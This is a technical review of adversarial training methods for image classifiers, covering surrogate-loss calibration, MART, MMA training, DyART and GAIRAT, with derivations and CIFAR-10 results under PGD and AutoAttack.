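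Bao, Scott and Sugiyama (2020), in *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification*, proved that no convex loss is calibrated for the adversarial error when the classifier is linear. Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification*, proved that for classifiers in general, no convex loss that depends on the label times a score is calibrated for the adversarial error.

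The difficulty arises at inputs whose label is uncertain. Suppose a classifier outputs a score $f$, positive for one class and negative for the other, at an input where both labels are equally likely. The average logistic loss is lowest at $f=0$, where it is 0.69, compared with 1.13 at $f=2$ or $f=-2$. A score near zero does no harm without an attacker, because any prediction at this input is wrong half the time. But if the score is slightly positive at one point and slightly negative at another nearby, an attacker can always move to the side that makes the prediction wrong.

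In *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification*, Frank (2025) describes a distribution on which this happens. Both classes are uniform over the same ball of radius $\epsilon$. The classifier's score is $1/n$ everywhere except at the centre, where it is $-1/n$. As $n$ grows, the logistic loss approaches its minimum. But an attacker can move any positive input to the centre, where the classifier gets it wrong. The classifier already gets negative inputs wrong everywhere except at the centre, where a tiny shift is enough to cause an error. The adversarial error is therefore 100%, while a classifier that always gives the same answer would have an error of 50%.

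Some non-convex losses avoid the problem. Meunier and colleagues showed that a sigmoid loss, $1/(1+e^{f})$, is not calibrated either, but becomes calibrated when shifted to $1/(1+e^{f-\tau})$ with a positive $\tau$. For $\tau=1$ and an input with equally likely labels, the average loss is 0.73 at a score of zero and 0.51 at 5 or −5, so minimising it moves scores away from the boundary. They did not prove that shifted losses are consistent. In the adversarial setting, calibration is necessary for consistency but may not be sufficient. Bao and colleagues had stated that it always suffices, but withdrew the statement after *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses* (2021) gave a counterexample.

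MART has the same weakness in the two-class case, where its boosted loss is twice the logistic loss. When both labels are equally likely for an input, the expected boosted loss is lowest at a prediction of (0.5, 0.5). The KL penalty does not help, since it is almost zero when all the predicted probabilities near the input are almost 0.5. A classifier whose predictions vary slightly around 0.5 can therefore get arbitrarily close to MART's minimum even though the attacker succeeds every time.

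These results show what can go wrong for some data distributions, and there are exceptions. Bao and colleagues found that convex losses can be calibrated if no input is almost equally likely to have either label. Meunier and colleagues proved that the usual losses are consistent whenever some classifier makes no adversarial errors. Frank describes the distributions where the losses fail as atypical. He also gives the first bounds on how fast the adversarial error falls as the adversarial training loss approaches its minimum, though only for two classes. Most CIFAR-10 photographs have an unambiguous label, which suggests that the exceptions matter more there than the failures.

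This reassurance is weaker when the classifier must come from a restricted family, such as linear classifiers. *Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions and Algorithms for Adversarial Robustness* (Awasthi, Mao and colleagues, 2023) studies consistency within such a family, called H-consistency. It constructs a problem that some linear classifier solves without any adversarial errors, but on which minimising the TRADES loss leads to a different linear classifier. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) adds that, for most families used in practice, a small excess in a convex loss maximised over perturbations does not guarantee a small excess adversarial error.

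Awasthi and colleagues also tested whether a loss with better guarantees trains better networks. Their loss adds a penalty on how far an attack can change the differences between logits to a clean classification loss. On CIFAR-10, it beat TRADES at three network sizes, by 0.4 to 0.5 points under AutoAttack and by 1.3 to 1.7 points in clean accuracy. The robustness gain is small, though it appears at all three sizes, so the choice between a consistent and an inconsistent loss does not seem to be the main limit on robust accuracy on this dataset.

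### Removing and replacing parts

Wang and colleagues tested each part of MART by training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and plotting its accuracy under PGD-20.

Removing the weight, the KL penalty or both significantly lowered robust accuracy. The weight improved robust accuracy by a constant amount throughout training, while the KL penalty mainly helped reduce overfitting after epoch 80. Replacing boosted cross-entropy with plain cross-entropy lowered robustness at every stage. Computing boosted cross-entropy on the original images, which makes MART resemble TRADES, led to severe overfitting late in training.

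The test of the weight $1-p_y$ is not entirely clear, because the weight is always below 1 and removing it while keeping $\lambda$ fixed both strengthens the penalty on every image and changes how the penalty is distributed across images. For example, an image with $p_y=0.9$ would receive ten times its former penalty. A version without the weight but with a smaller $\lambda$ would have separated the two effects.

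Another experiment applied boosted cross-entropy to all the training images and the weighted penalty to a random 0%, 50%, 75% or 100% of them. Robustness rose steadily as that share increased. Wang and colleagues took this as confirmation that it helps to treat misclassified and correctly classified images differently. But because they picked the images at random, the result shows only that the penalty helps, not whether directing it at misclassified images helps.

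Finally, they varied $\lambda$ from 0.5 to 50 for both MART and TRADES. MART was more robust at every value and its results varied less. This stability is probably partly because, with a small $\lambda$, MART still trains on adversarial examples through boosted cross-entropy, whereas TRADES approaches ordinary training on clean images.

### The claimed accuracies

For their main comparison, Wang and colleagues trained a WideResNet-34-10 with each method. In the table below, "best" is the highest robust accuracy at any checkpoint, and "last" is the accuracy at the end of training. All figures are percentages on the CIFAR-10 test images.

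| Method | Clean | PGD-20, best | PGD-20, last | CW, best | CW, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 87.30 | 52.68 | 49.31 | 50.73 | 48.47 |
| TRADES | 84.22 | 56.40 | 53.16 | 51.98 | 51.12 |
| MART | 84.17 | 58.56 | 57.39 | 54.58 | 54.53 |

Under PGD-20, MART leads TRADES by 4.2 points at the last epoch but by only 2.2 at the best one. About half of the last-epoch lead comes from TRADES deteriorating late in training, which early stopping would largely prevent. Compared with standard adversarial training, MART gains 5.9 points of robust accuracy at the best checkpoint but loses 3.1 points of clean accuracy.

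MART's lead over TRADES was wider on a smaller network, with 55.57% accuracy against 50.25% under PGD-20. TRADES ran with a weight of 4 in that comparison, but Zhang and colleagues had used 6 for their most robust network, so the baseline may have been weaker than necessary.

Wang and colleagues also extended MART to unlabelled images, following a method called robust self-training (RST). They first train an ordinary classifier on the labelled images and use its predictions as labels for the unlabelled ones. Then they train a new network on both sets with the MART loss instead of the TRADES loss that RST uses. With 500,000 unlabelled images and a WideResNet-28-10, MART reached 65.04% accuracy under PGD-20, compared with 63.10% for RST and 62.76% for UAT++, another semi-supervised method. Its clean accuracy was 86.30%, 3.4 points below RST's 89.70%. With 100,000 unlabelled images and a WideResNet-34-8,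 MART's robust accuracy was 2.3 points higher than RST's and its clean accuracy 1.6 points lower.

Predicted labels are sometimes wrong, which could hurt MART more than RST. If the new network recognises an image correctly but the predicted label is wrong, MART treats the image as misclassified and gives it a large weight, and the added term in the boosted loss lowers the probability of the true class. Wang and colleagues did not examine whether this happened often enough to explain any of the lost clean accuracy.

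### Checks for gradient masking

A network can appear robust because its gradients mislead the attack, a problem known as gradient masking. Wang and colleagues checked their networks for this in three ways.

- **Weak and strong attacks.** A single gradient step (FGSM) left the smaller network with 65.65% accuracy, and PGD-20 left it with 55.57%. If masking were severe, the stronger attack might have done no better.
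- **Attacks without access to the network.** Perturbations computed on a separate network, a ResNet-50, left MART with 82.70%. Attacks that used MART's own gradients did far more damage, so those gradients carry useful information.
- **An attack without gradients.** SPSA, which estimates the direction of the attack from the network's outputs alone, did not reduce accuracy below the level reached by PGD.

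The checks make severe gradient masking unlikely, but they are weak evidence against a milder form in which PGD on cross-entropy works yet misses many adversarial examples. In that case, the comparison between FGSM and PGD and the comparison with the separate network would both come out the same way. SPSA is a better test, but it has to estimate a gradient over thousands of pixel values and is often less effective than a well-aimed gradient attack, so its failure to beat PGD is also weak evidence.

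The CW results already suggested that PGD overstates MART's robustness. On the large network, changing the attack's objective from cross-entropy to the difference between logits lowered MART's best result by another 4.0 points, compared with 2.0 for standard adversarial training. TRADES lost 4.4, so the larger drop is not unique to MART. Wang and colleagues released their code and trained networks, so others could test them with stronger attacks. Yang and colleagues trained their own WideResNet-34-10 with MART and measured 57.84% accuracy under PGD-20, close to the published figure, but 51.84% under AutoAttack.

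## How does MMA training enlarge each example's distance to the boundary?

MMA training adjusts the size of each image's perturbation, whereas MART perturbs all images by up to the same epsilon and adjusts how strongly each one counts in training. For each correctly classified image, MMA training searches for the nearest point on the decision boundary and trains the network to classify that point correctly, which pushes the boundary away from the image. It repeats the search each time the image comes up in training, so the perturbation grows as the boundary moves away.

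### The objective

Let $L(\delta,\theta)$ be the largest wrong logit minus the correct one when the network classifies the perturbed image $x+\delta$. This is the logit margin with its sign reversed, so it is negative where the network is right and zero on the boundary. The input margin is then the solution of a minimisation problem:

$$d_\theta(x,y)=\min_\delta \|\delta\| \quad\text{subject to}\quad L(\delta,\theta)\ge 0$$

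Ding and colleagues call the perturbation that attains this minimum the shortest successful perturbation, $\delta^*$. For a misclassified image, $\delta^*$ and the margin are both zero. Standard adversarial training searches for the highest loss at a fixed perturbation size, whereas the margin is the smallest perturbation size at which the loss reaches zero.

MMA training minimises

$$\sum_{i\ \text{correct}}\max\{0,\;d_{\max}-d_\theta(x_i,y_i)\}\;+\;\beta\sum_{j\ \text{misclassified}}\mathrm{CE}\big(p(x_j),y_j\big)$$

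The first sum is a hinge loss, which falls as a margin grows and stays at zero once the margin reaches $d_{\max}$. With $d_{\max}$ = 12/255, an image with a margin of 5/255 contributes 7/255, and one with a margin of 15/255 contributes nothing. The second sum is the ordinary loss on unperturbed images that the model misclassifies, and $\beta$ balances the two sums.

Unlike in Wang and colleagues' subset experiment, the set of unperturbed images changes during training, because an image joins the first sum as soon as the network classifies it correctly.

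Margin maximisation comes from support vector machines, which are mostly linear classifiers that maximise the smallest margin in the training set. MMA training instead maximises the average margin, up to the cap. A single ambiguous image therefore cannot determine the boundary, but the average can rise while some images remain close to it.

### Why the margin's gradient is hard to compute

Increasing the margin by gradient descent requires its gradient with respect to the parameters $\theta$. Danskin's theorem, which justifies the update in standard adversarial training, applies only when the set of allowed perturbations is the same for all $\theta$. It does not apply here because the constraint is $L(\delta,\theta)\ge 0$, and changing $\theta$ moves the boundary and changes which perturbations succeed.

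Ding and colleagues get around this with two facts about $\delta^*$. At the nearest boundary point, the size of the perturbation and the loss increase fastest in the same direction, so their gradients are proportional: $\nabla_\delta\|\delta^*\| = c\,\nabla_\delta L$ for some positive $c$. And $\delta^*$ has to stay on the boundary when $\theta$ changes. Differentiating $L(\delta^*(\theta),\theta)=0$ gives

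$$\nabla_\theta L+\nabla_\delta L\cdot\frac{\partial\delta^*}{\partial\theta}=0$$

The margin is $\|\delta^*(\theta)\|$, so its gradient is $c\,\nabla_\delta L\cdot\partial\delta^*/\partial\theta$, which by the equation above equals

$$\nabla_\theta d_\theta = -c\,\nabla_\theta L(\delta^*,\theta)$$

The awkward term, which describes how $\delta^*$ itself moves, has dropped out. To enlarge the margin, it is enough to find $\delta^*$, hold it fixed and lower the loss there. (The published formula lacks the minus sign, but the accompanying text draws the right conclusion.)

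For the linear classifier from the first section, with weights (3, −1) and bias −1, the boundary point nearest the input (0.6, 0.4) is (0.5, 0.5), and the l-infinity margin is 0.1. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*, later proved that for the l-infinity norm $c$ is one divided by the l1 norm of the gradient with respect to the input, here 1/4. Raising the bias by 0.04 raises the score at the boundary point by 0.04, so the margin should grow by 0.01. The score at the input becomes 0.44, which gives the expected margin of 0.44/4 = 0.11.

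The result assumes that the shortest successful perturbation is unique, that the loss and the norm are twice continuously differentiable around it, and that a certain matrix of their derivatives has full rank. Common networks violate the differentiability assumption because their ReLU units have kinks, and the l-infinity norm violates it too.

For ReLU networks, Ding and colleagues therefore prove a weaker statement that needs only uniqueness. There is a direction in which a small enough change of the parameters both lowers the loss at $\delta^*$ and increases the margin. Among all perturbations no larger than the current margin, the highest value of $L$ is exactly zero. If an update makes this highest value negative, none of these perturbations succeeds any more, so the margin must have grown.

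Uniqueness matters because an image can have two equally near boundary points. Suppose the input is a single number and the boundary lies at a distance of 2 on either side. An update that lowers the loss at the right boundary point may move that point out to 3, but the margin is still 2 if the left point hasn't moved. If the left point moves in to 1.5 at the same time, the margin shrinks.

### From the margin to a trainable loss

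The gradient of $L$ jumps whenever a different wrong class takes the lead, and Ding and colleagues found it unstable in training. It also uses only two of the logits. They replaced the maximum with a smooth version, the soft logit margin loss:

$$L_{\mathrm{SLM}}=\log\sum_{j\neq y}e^{z_j}-z_y$$

This loss is zero when $p_y=0.5$, where the correct class is as probable as all the wrong classes combined. If a network outputs logits (2, 1.5, 1.5) for an image of the first class, it classifies the image correctly and $L=-0.5$. But $p_y$ is only 0.45 and $L_{\mathrm{SLM}}$ is 0.19, so the image lies beyond the soft boundary. $L_{\mathrm{SLM}}$ is never below $L$ and exceeds it by at most the logarithm of the number of wrong classes, which is 2.2 on CIFAR-10. The distance to the soft boundary is therefore a lower bound on the true margin, and MMA training maximises this lower bound.

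As a last simplification, MMA training replaces the soft logit margin loss with cross-entropy. The cross-entropy gradient is the soft logit margin gradient multiplied by $1-p_y$, so both point in the same direction. On the soft boundary this factor is one half for every image, so the substitution doesn't change the relative weights of the images. Cross-entropy at a correctly located $\delta^*$ also always equals $\log 2$, or 0.69, however large the margin has become, so progress is measured by the length of the perturbation instead of the loss. Ding and colleagues therefore chose their final networks by the average margin on 5,000 held-out images.

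The training loss, before one more addition, is

$$L_{\mathrm{MMA}}=\sum_{\substack{i\ \text{correct}\\ d_i<d_{\max}}}\mathrm{CE}\big(p(x_i+\delta_i^*),y_i\big)+\sum_{j\ \text{misclassified}}\mathrm{CE}\big(p(x_j),y_j\big)$$

This version omits the factor $c$, which differs from image to image. Each image's gradient still points in the right direction, but the sum of these gradients no longer follows the gradient of the average margin.

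### Searching for the shortest successful perturbation

Ding and colleagues approximate $\delta^*$ with Adaptive Norm PGD (AN-PGD), an attack that combines ordinary PGD with a search along a line.

Suppose the search found a margin of 6/255 for an image in the previous epoch. AN-PGD starts with ten PGD steps at a limit of 6/255. If the perturbed image crosses the boundary, the true margin is at most 6/255, and AN-PGD finds the crossing point by bisecting the straight line back to the original image. Ten bisections locate it to within 0.01/255. If the PGD attack fails, the search continues outwards along the same line, up to 1.05 times $d_{\max}$.

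The search finds a point on the soft boundary but not necessarily the nearest one, because PGD picks the direction that raises the loss most within 6/255. The estimated margin can therefore be too large but not too small. If it is too large, the network trains on a more distant point than it should, or the image drops out of the hinge term even though its true margin is still below $d_{\max}$. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that the search is not guaranteed to find the nearest point and note that standard adversarial training has the same problem.

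They also noticed that training on $L_{\mathrm{MMA}}$ alone made the loss very flat around the images. On a flat loss PGD gets little guidance, so it finds poor approximations of $\delta^*$ and training suffers. Their remedy was to add the ordinary loss on all clean images:

$$\tfrac13\sum_{\text{all}}\mathrm{CE}\big(p(x_i),y_i\big)+\tfrac23\,L_{\mathrm{MMA}}$$

MMA Training tested three pairs of weights and used this pair in all experiments. Lowering the loss on the clean image makes the loss rise more steeply between that image and the boundary, which helps the attack. A training update now works as follows.

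1. Classify the clean images in the batch and separate the misclassified ones from the rest.
2. For each correctly classified image, run AN-PGD, starting from the margin stored in the previous epoch, and store the new estimate.
3. Discard the perturbed image if the estimate is $d_{\max}$ or more.
4. Update the parameters on the clean misclassified images with weight 1, the clean correctly classified images with weight 1/3 and the remaining perturbed images with weight 2/3.

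To test the effect of adding the clean loss, Ding and colleagues compared attacks that used the network's own gradients with a larger set that also included transfer attacks, which are perturbations computed on other networks. With $d_{\max}$ = 32/255 and no clean loss, robust accuracy at 8/255 was 53.70% under the first set and 46.31% under the larger one. The first set had therefore missed many adversarial examples. With the clean loss, the gap shrank from 7.4 points to 3.0.

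The effect on robustness was less clear. With one random seed, the clean loss raised accuracy at 8/255 under the larger set from 46.31% to 47.18%. With another, it lowered accuracy from 47.12% to 45.95%. It raised average accuracy over eight epsilons from 4/255 to 32/255 by 1.4 points with the first seed and 0.6 with the second.

### What a fixed epsilon does to the margin

The same analysis explains when standard adversarial training enlarges margins. Suppose that, before an update, the maximum of $L$ within epsilon of the image is $\rho$. A successful update brings this maximum below $\rho$, so the distance at which $L$ reaches $\rho$ increases to beyond epsilon. This distance is the margin only when $\rho = 0$, because the margin is the distance at which $L$ reaches zero.

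- **Epsilon equal to the margin.** Then $\rho$ is zero, the two distances coincide, and the update enlarges the margin itself.
- **Epsilon below the margin.** Then $\rho$ is negative. $L$ reaches $\rho$ before it reaches zero, so training increases a lower bound on the margin.
- **Epsilon above the margin.** Then $\rho$ is positive. $L$ reaches $\rho$ only beyond the boundary, so training increases an upper bound, and the margin can go either way.

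A one-dimensional example shows how the margin can shrink. Suppose $L$ at distance $d$ from the image is $d-2$ before the update and $0.25d-0.25$ after it, and epsilon is 4.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Loss at distance 4 | 2 | 0.75 |
| Distance at which the loss reaches 2 | 4 | 9 |
| Margin (distance at which the loss reaches 0) | 2 | 1 |

The loss at epsilon has fallen by more than half and the upper bound has more than doubled, but the image is now easier to attack. MMA training would measure the loss at distance 2, where it has risen from 0 to 0.25. An update that lowered the loss there could not have made the image easier to attack.

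A lower bound on the margin does not guarantee that the margin grows. Suppose epsilon is 1 and an update changes the loss at distance $d$ from $d-2$ to $5d-6.2$. The highest loss within the limit falls from −1 to −1.2, but the margin, which is the distance where the loss reaches zero, shrinks from 2 to 1.24. It cannot shrink below 1 while the highest loss within the limit is negative, so the image stays robust at the epsilon used in training.

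The argument holds exactly for $L$. Ding and colleagues extend it to cross-entropy using the soft logit margin loss. They conclude that standard adversarial training approximately maximises a lower bound on the margin when epsilon is no greater than the distance to the soft boundary.

At the start of training, nearly all margins are close to zero, so any useful epsilon exceeds them. Ding and colleagues inferred that starting with a small epsilon should help. They tested this with PGDLS (PGD with linear scaling), which is standard adversarial training with an epsilon that grows linearly from zero to its final value over the first 50 epochs. On CIFAR-10, training with epsilon fixed at 24/255 gave 10.90% clean accuracy, about what guessing among ten classes would give. PGDLS with the same final epsilon reached 58.36% clean accuracy and 41.13% robust accuracy at 8/255. On MNIST with an epsilon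 of 0.45, clean accuracy was 11.35% with the fixed epsilon and 98.89% with PGDLS.

These results fit the theory, but starting with an easier task could also help training for other reasons. At an epsilon of 8/255, early margins are also smaller than epsilon, yet increasing epsilon gradually made little difference, with 46.19% robust accuracy for PGDLS and 46.47% for the fixed epsilon. Increasing an upper bound on the margins seems to do little harm unless epsilon is much larger than the margins.

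### The evidence for MMA training

Ding and colleagues' main experiment used a WideResNet-28-4 on CIFAR-10. PGD-8 denotes standard adversarial training at 8/255, and MMA-32 denotes MMA training with $d_{\max}$ = 32/255. They attacked each test image 320 times, with ten 100-step PGD runs on the network itself and 310 perturbations transferred from other networks. They counted an image as robust only if every attack failed. The last column below averages clean accuracy and the eight robust accuracies at epsilons from 4/255 to 32/255. All figures are percentages.

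| Training | Clean | Robust at 8/255 | Robust at 16/255 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-8 | 85.14 | 46.47 | 12.33 | 27.27 |
| PGD-16 | 68.86 | 46.09 | 22.73 | 28.28 |
| PGD-24 | 10.90 | 10.34 | 10.00 | 9.95 |
| PGDLS-24 | 58.36 | 41.13 | 23.76 | 26.53 |
| MMA-12 | 88.59 | 43.42 | 11.45 | 26.87 |
| MMA-20 | 86.56 | 46.89 | 16.55 | 28.86 |
| MMA-32 | 84.36 | 47.18 | 18.91 | 29.39 |
| TRADES | 84.92 | 52.92 | 18.23 | 30.46 |

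Ding and colleagues claimed good average robustness over many epsilons and low sensitivity to the method's main setting, but they did not claim the highest robust accuracy at 8/255. They recommended MMA training for cases where the attack size is unknown.

The table supports the claim that MMA training is less sensitive to $d_{\max}$ than fixed-epsilon training is to epsilon. Raising $d_{\max}$ from 12/255 to 32/255 lowers clean accuracy by 4.2 points. Raising the fixed epsilon from 8/255 to 16/255 lowers it by 16.3 points, and 24/255 produces an unusable network. No method achieves real robustness at 32/255, but MMA training with $d_{\max}$ = 32/255 still produces a usable network, because images that the network cannot move that far from the boundary are still trained at their own smaller distances.

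At 8/255, however, MMA-32 is no better than PGD-8. One MMA-32 network leads by 0.7 points, but a second with a different random seed scored 45.95%, below PGD-8. MMA-32 does better at larger epsilons. At 16/255, the two MMA-32 networks scored 18.91% and 18.24%, against 12.33% for PGD-8.

TRADES beat MMA-32 by 5.7 points at 8/255 and had the higher average, falling behind only from 16/255 onwards. The comparison cannot show which loss is better, because Ding and colleagues used the published TRADES network, a WideResNet-34-10, which is much larger than theirs. AutoAttack later lowered MMA's figures further, as discussed below.

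### Did the margins actually grow?

Ding and colleagues tracked the margins of 500 randomly chosen CIFAR-10 training images. They measured the margins in the l2 (Euclidean) norm because a fast and accurate attack was available for it. At the end of training, 37.8% of the images had a margin below 0.05 under PGD-2.5 (standard adversarial training with an l2 epsilon of 2.5), compared with 20.4% under MMA-3.0. Ding and colleagues concluded that training with a fixed epsilon "gives up" on hard images while enlarging the margins of easy ones.

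Much of this difference probably comes from misclassified images, whose margin is zero by definition. PGD-2.5 misclassified 34.8% of the test images and MMA-3.0 misclassified 17.9%. This 16.9-point difference is close to the 17.4-point difference in the share of images with small margins. PGD-2.5 was also a weak baseline, because an l2 epsilon of 2.5 is very large for CIFAR-10.

The paper's appendix allows a fairer comparison because it lists the smallest successful l2 perturbations that the CW attack found for the first 1,000 test images.

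| Training | Margin, 25th percentile | Median margin | Margin, 75th percentile | Mean margin | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-1.0 | 0.30 | 0.91 | 1.62 | 1.01 | 83.8 |
| PGD-2.5 | 0.00 | 0.88 | 2.10 | 1.19 | 65.2 |
| MMA-2.0 | 0.26 | 0.92 | 1.62 | 1.03 | 84.2 |
| MMA-3.0 | 0.21 | 0.92 | 1.73 | 1.09 | 81.2 |

PGD-1.0 and MMA-2.0 have almost identical margin distributions, so a single well-chosen epsilon produced nearly the same spread of margins as a separate epsilon for each image. Ding and colleagues make the same point about PGD-1.0 in the appendix. PGD-2.5 has the highest mean margin, even though MMA training is meant to increase the average margin. MMA training was easier to tune here, but standard adversarial training could match the margins it reached.

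On MNIST with the l-infinity norm, PGDLS did at least as well as MMA training, which led Ding and colleagues to suspect that a schedule shared by all images is enough for an easy dataset. With the l2 norm, MMA-6.0 had a larger mean margin than PGD-4.0 (2.76 versus 2.53) and higher clean accuracy (97.7% versus 91.8%).

### Estimating the margin without an attack

Before MMA training, several groups had tried to enlarge input margins without running an attack at all. Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification*, used the first-order estimate described in the first section. For the l-infinity norm, their loss for a wrong class $j$ is

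$$\max\Big\{0,\;\gamma+\frac{z_j-z_y}{\|\nabla_x z_j-\nabla_x z_y\|_1}\Big\}$$

where $\gamma$ is the desired margin. They take the sum or the maximum over the wrong classes. A correctly classified image at an estimated distance $d$ from the boundary pays $\gamma-d$ until it reaches the desired margin. A misclassified image pays $\gamma+d$, because it first has to get back to the boundary and then move a further $\gamma$ beyond it. MMA training, by contrast, uses ordinary cross-entropy for misclassified images.

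The estimate is exact for linear classifiers but can be far off when the logits curve. Suppose the logit margin at position $x$ on a line is $1-x^2$. For an image at 0.1, the margin is 0.99 and its slope is −0.2, so the estimated distance is 4.95. The boundary is at 1, only 0.9 away. A network can thus satisfy the loss by flattening its logit margin around the training images, without moving the boundary.

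The denominator already contains derivatives, so differentiating it with respect to the parameters requires second derivatives, which take a lot of memory. Elsayed and colleagues treated the denominator as a constant during the update and recomputed it at the next step. On MNIST, they found little difference in accuracy between this and using the full gradient.

In principle, the shortcut can constantly push training towards larger logits that don't improve robustness. Doubling the weights and bias of the linear classifier above leaves its margin at 0.1, but with the denominator frozen at 4, the margin appears to rise to 0.2. MMA training avoids this because it lowers the loss at the boundary point, where the score is zero and stays zero when the weights and bias are doubled.

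Elsayed and colleagues also applied the loss to the network's hidden layers, which worked better than using the input alone. Training took 20% to 60% longer than with cross-entropy, far less than adversarial training adds. On ImageNet, accuracy under a one-step attack with an epsilon of 0.1 rose from 33% to 44%. But they tested robustness only with FGSM and its iterated form, neither of which is designed to cope with flat gradients. Ding and colleagues judged in 2020 that first-order methods had not yet achieved strong robustness.

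### Correcting how the boundary moves

MMA's guarantee concerns one image at a time, but every update affects all images. To measure these side effects, Xu and colleagues derived a formula for the speed at which the boundary moves away from an image during an update, which is the rate of change of the image's margin. They then applied one step of standard adversarial training at 8/255 to a ResNet-18 and computed this speed for every correctly classified image in the batch.

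Among images with margins below 8/255, the boundary moved closer to 28.8% of them when the network had previously had only ordinary training, and to 29.4% when it was already partly robust. This happened even though the update was computed on these images, and Xu and colleagues call it conflicting dynamics. Over a whole training run, margins grow more than they shrink, and *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) confirms that adversarial training increases the distance to the boundary and makes the boundary less curved.

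Their method, DyART (dynamics-aware robust training), adds a cost on each image's margin $R$ to the ordinary loss on clean images. The cost is

$$h(R)=\tfrac{1}{\alpha}e^{-\alpha R}\quad\text{for } R<r_0$$

and zero for larger margins. It falls faster when $R$ is small, so the optimiser gains more by enlarging a small margin than a large one. In addition, DyART differs from MMA training in three ways.

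- **The gradient keeps its scale.** DyART divides each image's contribution by the l1 norm of the logit margin's gradient at the boundary point, the factor $c$ that MMA training omits. If this norm is 4 for one image and 1 for another, lowering the loss by 0.04 moves the boundary by 0.01 for the first and by 0.04 for the second. DyART takes this into account, whereas MMA training treats the two alike.
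- **The soft boundary is closer to the real one.** DyART multiplies the wrong logits by 5 before smoothing them and divides the result by 5. On CIFAR-10 the smoothed logit margin then differs from the exact one by at most 0.44 instead of 2.2.
- **The search aims for the nearest point.** DyART uses an adapted form of FAB, one of AutoAttack's four attacks, which repeatedly approximates the boundary by a flat surface and steps onto it while staying close to the original image. The smoothing means that each step needs one gradient computation instead of one per class.

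Because misclassified images have no margin to enlarge, DyART starts with a burn-in of ten epochs of ordinary training. Xu and colleagues repeated the speed measurement with DyART. In the network with ordinary training, the boundary approached 15.3% of the most vulnerable images, down from 29.2% under standard adversarial training.

The gains in robust accuracy were smaller. On CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet-28-10, DyART reached 54.69% under AutoAttack at 8/255, compared with 54.28% for TRADES and 53.20% for standard adversarial training. Its clean accuracy was 85.55%, 2.6 points above TRADES and equal to standard adversarial training. TRADES was ahead at 12/255 and 16/255.

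Giving priority to small margins seems to account for little of DyART's lead over MMA training. In the main CIFAR-10 experiment $\alpha$ was 3 and $r_0$ was 16/255, so an image at the edge of the range still received 83% of the weight of an image on the boundary. Xu and colleagues also tried setting $\alpha$ to 0, which removes the priority, in networks with a different normalisation layer. Robust accuracy was then 49.65%, against 50.03% for the best setting and 38.61% for MMA training. Clean accuracy was 83.85%, against 85.64% for the best setting.

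### Simple and complex margin losses compared

In August 2025, Brooks and colleagues tried to find out which of those differences matter. They trained a VGG-16, a smaller and older type of network, on CIFAR-10 with Elsayed's loss on the input layer, and then added parts of DyART. They tested each network at 8/255 with AutoAttack and with one of its four components, APGD-CE, an improved PGD attack on cross-entropy. The table gives results, in percent, for the version of each network that did best under APGD-CE.

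| Loss | Clean | APGD-CE | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | 89.24 | 0 | 0 |
| Elsayed's loss | 87.35 | 14.29 | 0 |
| With burn-in | 86.44 | 27.64 | 0 |
| With burn-in and exponential cost | 83.60 | 49.26 | 0.13 |
| With FAB search | 85.24 | 5.40 | 0 |
| With FAB search and soft boundary | 85.26 | 25.70 | 0 |
| DyART | 72.81 | 33.52 | 33.24 |

Under APGD-CE, the best simple loss beats DyART by almost 16 points and has much higher clean accuracy. Under AutoAttack, it has practically no robustness, while DyART loses only 0.3 points. Brooks and colleagues conclude that a burn-in period and an exponential cost both help, and that a more precise estimate of the margin does not necessarily help. They base these conclusions on the APGD-CE results, but AutoAttack breaks all of these variants, so the differences between them are little evidence about robustness.

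The DyART paper attributes the method's success to its accurate margin gradient. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate the gradient's effect, because the variants with FAB also lack DyART's exponential cost, and no variant replaces only the gradient.

The frozen denominator suggests one way the simple losses could have produced such misleading scores. If training inflates the logits, the network's probabilities come very close to 0 and 1, and the gradient of cross-entropy becomes almost too small to guide an attack. Dividing the logits by a constant before running APGD-CE would show whether this happened, without changing any prediction.

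## What happens when examples are weighted by how close they lie to the boundary?

Unlike MMA training, instance reweighting keeps one perturbation limit for all images and changes how much each image counts in the update. For $n$ training images with perturbed versions $\hat{x}_i$, the objective becomes

$$\min_\theta\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\omega_i\,\mathrm{CE}\big(p(\hat{x}_i),y_i\big)\qquad\text{with}\quad \omega_i\ge 0,\quad \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\omega_i=1$$

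The weights average 1, so giving some images more weight means giving others less. If every weight is 1, this is standard adversarial training.

Jingfeng Zhang, Jianing Zhu and colleagues introduced GAIRAT in *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training*, giving two arguments for emphasising hard images more than cross-entropy already does.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues mainly argued that a network has limited capacity and should use it on the images near the boundary. A ResNet-18 can fit all the clean CIFAR-10 training images, but after 100 epochs of adversarial training, networks of several sizes still misclassified many of the perturbed ones, and much larger networks did only a little better. With a perturbation limit of 16/255, the ResNet-18 hardly fitted even the clean images. They also noticed that the number of images that withstand the attack jumps when the learning rate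 first drops, and they attributed robust overfitting to this growing majority outweighing the rest.

The other argument, called the blocking effect, is that adversarial training teaches a network to avoid large losses on perturbed images, so the size of the loss becomes a poor guide to which images matter. This motivated a measure of vulnerability that does not depend on the loss.

### GAIRAT counts the steps of the attack

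GAIRAT runs PGD from the clean image and counts the steps $\kappa$ that it takes to make the network wrong. A misclassified image has $\kappa=0$, and an image that withstands all $K$ steps has $\kappa=K$. The weight before normalisation is

$$w=\frac{1+\tanh\big(\lambda+5(1-2\kappa/K)\big)}{2}$$

The function tanh runs from −1 to 1, so $w$ lies between 0 and 1. A very large $\lambda$ brings every weight close to 1 and recovers standard adversarial training, while a smaller $\lambda$ moves more of the weight to the vulnerable images. With ten steps, the formula gives:

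| Steps needed, $\kappa$ | Weight for $\lambda=0$ | Weight for $\lambda=-1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 0.998 | 0.982 |
| 5 | 0.500 | 0.119 |
| 8 | 0.002 | 0.0003 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 0.000006 |

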